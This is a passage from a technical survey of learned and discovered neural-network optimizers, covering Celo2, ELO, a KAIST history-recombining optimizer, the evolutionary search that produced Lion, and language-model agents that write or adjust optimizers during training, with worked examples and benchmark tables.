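X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The formula leaves the directions unchanged and replaces each singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. For M, the values change as follows:

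| Iteration | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The values end up almost equal, though not exactly 1, and Celo2's normalization removes any common factor. The final update for M is about [[1.41, −0.05], [−0.05, 1.41]], times the learning rate.

Muon applies this procedure to momentum, and Celo2 applies it to the output of its learned network. The procedure removes the differences in strength between directions in that output, so Celo2's network determines which way a matrix moves but has almost no effect on how far.

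### From tiny images to GPT-3, ImageNet and Atari

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four tasks with 8×8 images. They then used it to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest model has the same dimensions as one in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and about 200,000 times as many weights as the largest network in meta-training. Celo2 stayed stable on all three models and reached lower losses than tuned AdamW and VeLO.

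The learned optimizer did need tuning. The team tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The best learning rate fell from 0.000464 for the smallest model to 0.00002 for the largest, a factor of 23. AdamW had at least as much tuning, including 13 learning rates on the smallest model.

On the ImageNet vision transformer, Celo2 lowered the loss faster than both AdamW and VeLO in a run 25 times as long as any in meta-training. The practical benefit was limited because the network started to overfit at about 66% test accuracy with every optimizer.

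The Atari tests used reinforcement learning on three games, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. In reinforcement learning, the gradients are noisy and the training data change as the agent improves. Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW, although it had been meta-trained only on image classification. This is better evidence of generality than a result on another image task would be, but the agents were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

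### How much of Celo2's performance is learned

Celo2-base, a simpler version, uses the learned rule for every parameter and omits orthogonalization and AdamW. It trained the 124-million-weight language model stably without them, so the learned rule does not need them to be stable. Adding orthogonalization after meta-training improved the result, as did using AdamW for one-dimensional parameters. Including them during meta-training helped more.

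Moudgil and colleagues also changed parts of Celo2-base one at a time and trained the 30-million-weight language model with each version:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| 32 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
| Separate output for magnitude | 3.900 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
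| 4 hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation made the biggest difference by far, and Moudgil and colleagues report that it let Celo2 use higher learning rates. Normalization helped only if it was also used during meta-training, apparently because the network has to learn its update rule under conditions where only the relative sizes of its outputs matter.

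The most direct test of the learned part is a comparison with Muon on the 124-million-weight model. Both optimizers used the same step scaling and used Adam in the same way for other parameters. Their updates differed only in that Muon orthogonalized momentum while Celo2 orthogonalized its network's output. Celo2's final loss was 3.35588 and Muon's was 3.35636. Without repeated runs, a gap of 0.0005 is too small to show that Celo2 is better, so the learned rule did about as well as momentum. Without the scaling borrowed from Muon, Celo2 ended slightly behind, at 3.36785.

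Much of Celo2's advantage over AdamW on language models may therefore come from orthogonalization. Still, a rule learned from 8×8 images matched the momentum in a leading optimizer for language models, and the team had not yet tried meta-training it on text.

### ELO: starting from the middle of a run

Huang and colleagues released ELO (efficient long-horizon learning) in July 2026. ELO is a method designed to spend less of meta-training on the early steps of a run. They applied it to both small_fc_lopt and Celo2.

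The first part of ELO is a resume buffer. After each unroll, the method saves the complete state from the step with the lowest loss, because the loss levels off or rises after that. The next unroll starts from the saved state with a probability of 80% and from fresh random weights otherwise, so a chain of linked unrolls is five unrolls long on average. Single unrolls never exceed 2,000 steps, but when Huang and colleagues raised the probability to 90%, the chains reached step 91,221. The saved state includes the perturbations that Persistent Evolution Strategies has accumulated, so the meta-gradient still accounts for the earlier part of the chain.

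By itself, the buffer made meta-training unstable. An untrained optimizer makes errors that compound, and resuming its runs exposes it to the worst of them before it has learned reliable steps. The second part of ELO is therefore a gradual hand-over from an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. At every inner step, both optimizers propose an update, and the optimizee's weights move by a mixture of the two:

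(1 − α) · expert's update + α · learned update

Over the course of meta-training, α rises steadily from 0 to 1. The meta-loss changes in the same way, from a penalty for differing from the expert to the optimizee's own loss. The penalty is

0.7 · (1 − cosine of the angle between the updates) + 0.3 · (difference between their lengths)

For example, suppose the expert's update is (0.3, 0.4) and the learned optimizer's is (0.4, 0.3). Both updates have length 0.5 and their cosine is 0.96, so the penalty is 0.7 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.028. A quarter of the way through meta-training, the weights move by (0.325, 0.375). By the end, the expert has no influence, so the learned optimizer can surpass it.

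Huang and colleagues also tested a baseline inspired by the 2020 method of Chen and colleagues, with imitation in separate rounds and gradually longer runs. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc_lopt | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc_lopt with longer runs and separate imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
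| small_fc_lopt with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO stabilized small_fc_lopt over long runs but added at most about half a point to Celo2, which was already stable. The learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW to avoid overfitting. Huang and colleagues tuned the augmentation for each method, so the comparison is fair, but someone who replaces AdamW without adjusting the augmentation may get a worse result. This test did not include Muon.

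AdamW was the best expert for small_fc_lopt, which handles each weight almost separately and can hardly imitate an operation on a whole matrix. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, which already includes orthogonalization. Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, about 24% longer than without ELO.

Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion. The largest model, which appears in an October 2026 revision of the paper, was trained on about 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). At that size, ELO again improved on plain Celo2 by a clear margin.

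Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers transfer to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones, and they attribute this to the four tiny meta-training tasks. They suggest combining ELO with μP. Celo2's best learning rate drops sharply between model sizes, which supports this suggestion because μP is meant to prevent such changes.

How they chose ELO's settings may also have contributed. They picked the expert by its results on the 30-million-weight language model, and the 80% resume probability by results on the 124-million-weight one, although 10% had worked better on a small image task. ELO's two wins over Muon therefore came on models used to choose its settings, so the largest model, where it lost, was a cleaner test.

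### Recombining stored gradients

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, presented an optimizer that divides the optimizee's weights into groups of up to 256. It stores averages of past gradients and predicts how much each average should count for the whole group, instead of predicting an update for each weight.

The averages cover separate periods that get longer further back. With three slots, the optimizer holds the following after seven steps:

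- the gradient from step 7
- the average of steps 5 and 6
- the average of steps 1 to 4

Six slots cover 63 steps in this way. A small transformer with 37,389 meta-parameters receives statistics about each slot, such as the size of the stored gradients and how well they line up with the weights. It outputs one coefficient per slot and an overall scale s between 0 and 2. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1.

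Suppose the coefficients for a group are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with s = 0.8. If one weight in the group has stored gradients of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, the weighted sum is 0.011 and the weight moves by −0.0088. The other 255 weights use the same coefficients with their own gradients.

This is a form of momentum in which the optimizer can change how much each past gradient counts at every step. It can temporarily give older gradients more influence over a group's update, whereas ordinary momentum always gives them less. But the formula doesn't divide by the typical size of a weight's gradient, so unlike Adam, the optimizer cannot give weights in the same group different step sizes.

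Even before meta-training, such a rule averages recent gradients. This sensible starting point probably explains why meta-training needed at most 64 outer updates, compared with 100,000 for Celo2. Choi and colleagues used four networks with 2,142 to 8,450 weights, in runs of 160 steps. They calculated the meta-gradient by backpropagating through 20 steps at a time, a method most other researchers had abandoned in favor of evolution strategies.

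The learned coefficients matter. When the team switched to equal coefficients early in a run on Fashion-MNIST but kept the learned scale, the training loss summed over the rest of the run was 16% to 17% higher. On a vision transformer with s fixed at 1, all three runs with equal coefficients diverged, while all three with learned coefficients finished.

Memory use is a drawback. Covering the whole history of a 250,000-step run takes 18 slots, or 18 stored numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam. Limiting the history to six slots gave similar results on most tasks but still takes three times Adam's storage.

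### Why Celo2 wins one comparison and loses another

Choi and colleagues compared learned optimizers on 12 tasks, with the default version of Adam as the reference:

| Optimizer | Average gain over default Adam |
|---|---|
| Optimizer of Choi and colleagues | +5.3% |
| VeLO | +4.5% |
| μLO | +0.4% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

The two studies tested Celo2 under different rules, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict its success against tuned AdamW. Choi and colleagues tested optimizers without tuning them for the task. VeLO and the team's own optimizer set their step sizes automatically, while Celo2 leaves that choice to the user. Choi's team ran Celo2 at a constant learning rate of 0.001 on the vision transformer and the graph networks. In the Celo2 team's ImageNet experiment, the best learning rate was 0.000046, about 22 times smaller, and a schedule lowered it to zero. Since Celo2's steps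 don't shrink by themselves, a high constant rate keeps the weights moving too far until training ends.

Celo2 trailed default Adam overall because of two of the 12 tasks. On the CIFAR-100 vision transformer, Celo2 reached 15.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for default Adam. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words, Celo2's loss was 5.16, compared with 3.78 for default Adam. Over the other ten tasks, Celo2 was about 0.4% ahead, based on the published figures.

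The 12 tasks are also smaller than those the Celo2 team used. Their networks have 32,000 to 6.9 million weights, and some runs last only 100 steps, whereas the Celo2 team tested language models with 30 million weights or more. In BERT-Tiny and its counterpart GPT-Tiny, the transformer layers contain only about 0.4 million weights, and nearly all the rest are embeddings. Celo2 leaves embeddings to AdamW, so its learned rule trained only about a tenth of BERT-Tiny. Choi and colleagues also used a learning rate and schedule that the Celo2 team had published for a much larger model. The poor result on BERT-Tiny may therefore be due more to those settings than to the learned rule.

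The winning optimizer's 5.3% average includes language-model results in which Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. When the winning optimizer trained every parameter, its loss on BERT-Tiny rose from 3.46 to 3.76, slightly below default Adam's, and it did worse than default Adam on GPT-Tiny.

In its largest test, on BERT-Base (110 million weights), the learned optimizer tied with Adam at a loss of 7.41. BERT-Tiny had reached less than half that loss in the same number of steps, so neither optimizer was training the larger model properly, and the tie is weak evidence of how well the method scales.

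The 12-task comparison supports using VeLO or the KAIST optimizer to train small networks without any tuning. The evidence is better for Celo2 when users tune the learning rate anyway, as developers of large models do, although Muon does about as well without any meta-training.

Moudgil and colleagues wrote in 2025 that optimizers like Celo needed more work before production use, and in October 2026 Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimizers as dominant in practice. The largest language models in the Celo2 and ELO experiments had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 10 to 13 billion tokens.

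## 2017–2026: update rules discovered as programs

In the optimizers described so far, a trained network computes the updates at every step. A rival approach searches instead for a short formula or program that people can read and add to their training code in a few lines. Genetic programming had produced learning rules of this kind in the 1990s, but only for tiny networks. In 2017, researchers began searching for rules that would use gradients from backpropagation to train networks of practical size.

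### Formulas from a fixed vocabulary

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built each update rule from five choices: two quantities, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. The quantities included the gradient g, its square and cube, running averages of all three, and the complete updates of Adam and RMSProp. The functions included the exponential, the square root and the sign, and the operations were mostly ordinary arithmetic. In this scheme, Adam uses the average gradient m̂ and the average squared gradient v̂, leaves m̂ unchanged, and divides it by the square root of v̂.

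A rule could chain up to four such groups, with later groups reusing earlier results. Bello and colleagues limited each search to part of the vocabulary, which still left between a million and 100 billion possible rules.

An LSTM controller made the choices that defined each update rule. To score a rule, the researchers used it to train a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data, then measured accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. A search usually took less than a day on 100 CPUs.

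The researchers then tried dozens of the best rules on a larger network for 300 passes. Two simple families stood out:

PowerSign: step = η · g · exp(sign(g) · sign(m))
AddSign: step = η · g · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m))

Here g is the gradient and m is its running average. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 when g and m have the same sign, and divides it by 2.72 otherwise. AddSign doubles the gradient in the first case and skips the update in the second. For g = 0.02, PowerSign therefore uses 0.054 or 0.0074, and AddSign uses 0.04 or 0. Rprop had earlier used a similar comparison of signs.

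On ImageNet, a version of PowerSign trained a network for mobile phones to 73.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for RMSProp. It also beat Adam on a large translation system, scoring 25.0 against 24.5 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Adam did better on a small language model, with a perplexity of 63.3 against 64.8 (lower is better). When every method used learning-rate decay, both rules only matched plain gradient descent on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

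The rules did worse on transformers. Chen, Liang and colleagues (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023) tuned them for a small vision transformer on ImageNet, where both reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for AdamW. This is probably because neither rule divides a weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. The search that found the rules included no transformer tasks, so it could not penalize this omission.

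Esteban Real and colleagues gave evolutionary search much more freedom in *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which searched for complete learning algorithms starting from empty programs. On data labelled by random neural networks, the search found neural networks trained by gradient descent. When it started from a working algorithm instead, it found learning-rate decay on tasks that needed fast learning. The tasks were too small to produce an optimizer for practical use, but the project inspired the search that led to Lion.

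### The search that produced Lion

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, represented an optimizer as a program that takes a weight, its gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for the stored variables. Because there were only two stored variables, no program could need more memory than Adam. Unlike the 2017 formulas, a program could also change how it kept its running averages.

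The programs used more than 40 mathematical functions and could be of any length. Good ones were rare. In a random sample of 2 million, the best was still much worse than AdamW. The evolutionary search therefore started with 1,000 copies of AdamW and repeated three steps:

1. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
2. Insert a statement into the copy, delete one, or change one of its inputs.
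3. Score the new program, add it to the population and remove the oldest.

The search scored each program by using it to train a three-layer vision transformer or a two-layer language model, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU. Before training, the system checked each program for errors and identified which statements affected its output. About 89% of programs were equivalent to one it had already scored, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to run only 20,000 to 30,000. The whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days. As a control, the team tuned AdamW's constants with four times as much computation per search, and the result was clearly worse than the evolved programs.

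### Selection on larger tasks

As in Chalmers's experiments, a high score on the search tasks did not guarantee a good general rule. Chen and colleagues also tested programs on a task about 500 times larger. At some point in a search, results on the larger task began to decline while the search score kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 searches, and the searches where it happened late tended to produce better programs.

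The team therefore tested the promising programs on progressively larger tasks. Programs that beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than those in the search moved on to one 100 times larger. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger.

### Simplification by hand

The system automatically deleted the statements that had no effect on the output of the chosen program. Apart from weight decay and the learning rate, this left:

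g ← arcsin(clip(g))
m ← 0.1g + 0.9v
v ← 1.109m − 0.109g
update ← m / √(m²)
m ← cosh(update)

The researchers simplified the rest themselves. The last line has no effect, because the next step overwrites m before using it. Removing the clipping and the arcsine did not hurt performance. The fraction m / √(m²) is just the sign of m. Substituting the second line into the third, with 1.109 rounded to 1.1, gives an ordinary running average, v ← 0.01g + 0.99v.

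Rounding the constants lowered the decay factor from 0.998 to 0.99, which shortened the average from more than 500 steps to about 100, so the final rule is partly the researchers' own work.

With v renamed m, and λ for the strength of weight decay, Lion is:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g
θ ← θ − η · (sign(c) + λθ)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

### One step of Lion

Take a weight θ = 0.5 with m = 0.02, η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. If the new gradient is −0.1, then

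c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.008

A single gradient in the opposite direction was not enough to reverse the step. The sign is +1, so the weight falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.5) to 0.49985, and m becomes 0.0188.

If the gradient is −0.3 instead, c is −0.012 and its sign is −1, so the weight rises to 0.50005. The stored average m is still positive, at 0.0168, so a rule that used the sign of m would have lowered the weight. Lion responds to the latest gradient while keeping a long memory. When Chen and colleagues replaced the two averages with one, accuracy on the small vision transformer fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW.

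The sign also discards the size of c, so every weight moves by η before weight decay. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, Adam's steps are typically about 0.23η with its usual settings, while Lion still takes full steps in random directions. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, often a tenth as large in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It also needs larger batches to reduce the noise. On a vision transformer, the best batch size was 4,096 images for Lion and 256 for AdamW.

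### What Lion achieved

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers in each comparison. The baseline is AdamW in the first three rows and Adafactor in the last two:

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Vision transformer (87 million weights) on ImageNet | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same, with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
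| Large image-and-text model, ImageNet without fine-tuning | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| 7.5-billion-weight language model, average of 21 language tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The fourth result beat the previous record by two percentage points. On an image generator, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in fewer than half the steps. Lion stores one number per weight where Adam stores two, and its steps usually ran 2% to 15% faster. Google also adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

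The evidence on language models was mixed from the start. On two small datasets, Lion needed as little as half the computation AdamW did, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. But on models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout. Chen and colleagues suggested that large, high-quality datasets reduce the differences between optimizers.

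Later comparisons were less favourable to Lion. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that it did poorly with small batches on a 124-million-weight model, as the noise argument predicts. Larger batches helped a lot, and Lion beat AdamW when the learning-rate warm-up was longer. The advantage disappeared at 720 million weights, even with batches of a million tokens.

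*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tuned Lion separately and found that it was at most 5% slower than AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights, but the gap widened with model size. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing the two at the same settings would have been unfair to Lion.

Developers of leading language models don't appear to have adopted it. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models on a public index. Every optimizer their developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam or Muon.

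### Language models that write optimizers

Random edits to a program mostly produce errors and duplicates, but a language model can propose sensible changes and give reasons for them. In *OPTScientist* (2026), several language-model agents form a hypothesis about what would improve training, write an optimizer to test it, train with that optimizer, criticize the results and revise. They write in a restricted programming language, so a compiler can reject many faulty programs before training. The agents can also extend the language if it cannot express an idea. One resulting optimizer, RS-MR, consistently beat Muon at training transformers while using about the same amount of memory. That result comes from the project's own benchmark, and Lion's history shows why other groups should test it too.

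All these searches end with a fixed rule. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model involved throughout training. Their system, OPAL (optimizer with an agent in the loop), uses Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor training and rewrite the optimizer's source code during the run. The agent can write a different rule for each group of weights and respond to events such as a sudden rise in the loss. It keeps nothing from earlier runs, so OPAL has no meta-training of its own.

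Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for someone with a new model or dataset who can afford only one serious training run. One test was a small language model for Amharic, from a project that trains models for 350 languages with one standard recipe. The score is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence, so lower is better:

| Recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
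| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL gained 2.37 bits over the official recipe in one attempt, while finding a better learning rate for the recipe gained 2.59. Ordinary tuning could therefore have achieved most of the agent's gain, although a sweep requires several training runs. OPAL's further gain over the swept recipe was only 0.16 bits, which would need repeated runs to confirm.

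The researchers also trained a language model with 162 million weights in settings that had no tuned recipe: Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and English with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL started from a tuned version of Muon. In each setting it matched or beat the best of five recipes from a public leaderboard, which included AdamW, Shampoo and Muon. The OPAL results for Chinese and Thai are averages of three runs. OPAL also improved an image generator's FID score from 2.18 to 1.83 (lower is better).

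OPAL replaces some GPU time and human effort with language-model tokens. The tests on the 162-million-weight model compared losses after a fixed number of updates, so they didn't count the time or money the agent used. A full comparison would give the static recipes an equal budget for tuning.

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training and diagnoses what the network is failing to learn. The agent can then change the data, the loss or the architecture as well as the update rule, which makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from a better optimizer.

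### Programs compared with trained networks

Lion is much easier to interpret than the recurrent optimizers that researchers analysed in 2021. Its formula is enough to predict that it needs a small learning rate and large batches, but not that it would fall behind on larger language models. Ranganath therefore recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully across model sizes.

Lion takes less time and memory per step than Adam, whereas Celo2 and small_fc_lopt are slower than Adam and need more memory. However, searching for a program can take a lot of computation, because programs change in discrete jumps and there is no meta-gradient to guide the search. Finding Lion took far more computation than meta-training Celo2, though meta-training VeLO took about 40 times as many TPU-days as finding Lion.

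Discovered update rules did not always transfer to new tasks, even though a short formula has few constants to overfit. PowerSign and AddSign did poorly on transformers, and many of the programs in Lion's search failed on larger tasks. Lion and Celo2 both worked on problems thousands of times larger than those used to find them. Both fix the size of their steps by design and leave the learning rate to the user.

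A program search can only combine the functions it is given. The 2017 vocabulary could not express Lion's way of updating momentum, and the functions in Lion's search did not include matrix multiplication, which Muon needs. A trained network can represent rules that have no short formula. Language models can write almost any code, so they are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. But they are also trained on published optimizer research, so it can be hard to tell whether a rule they write is new or a variation on one in that research.
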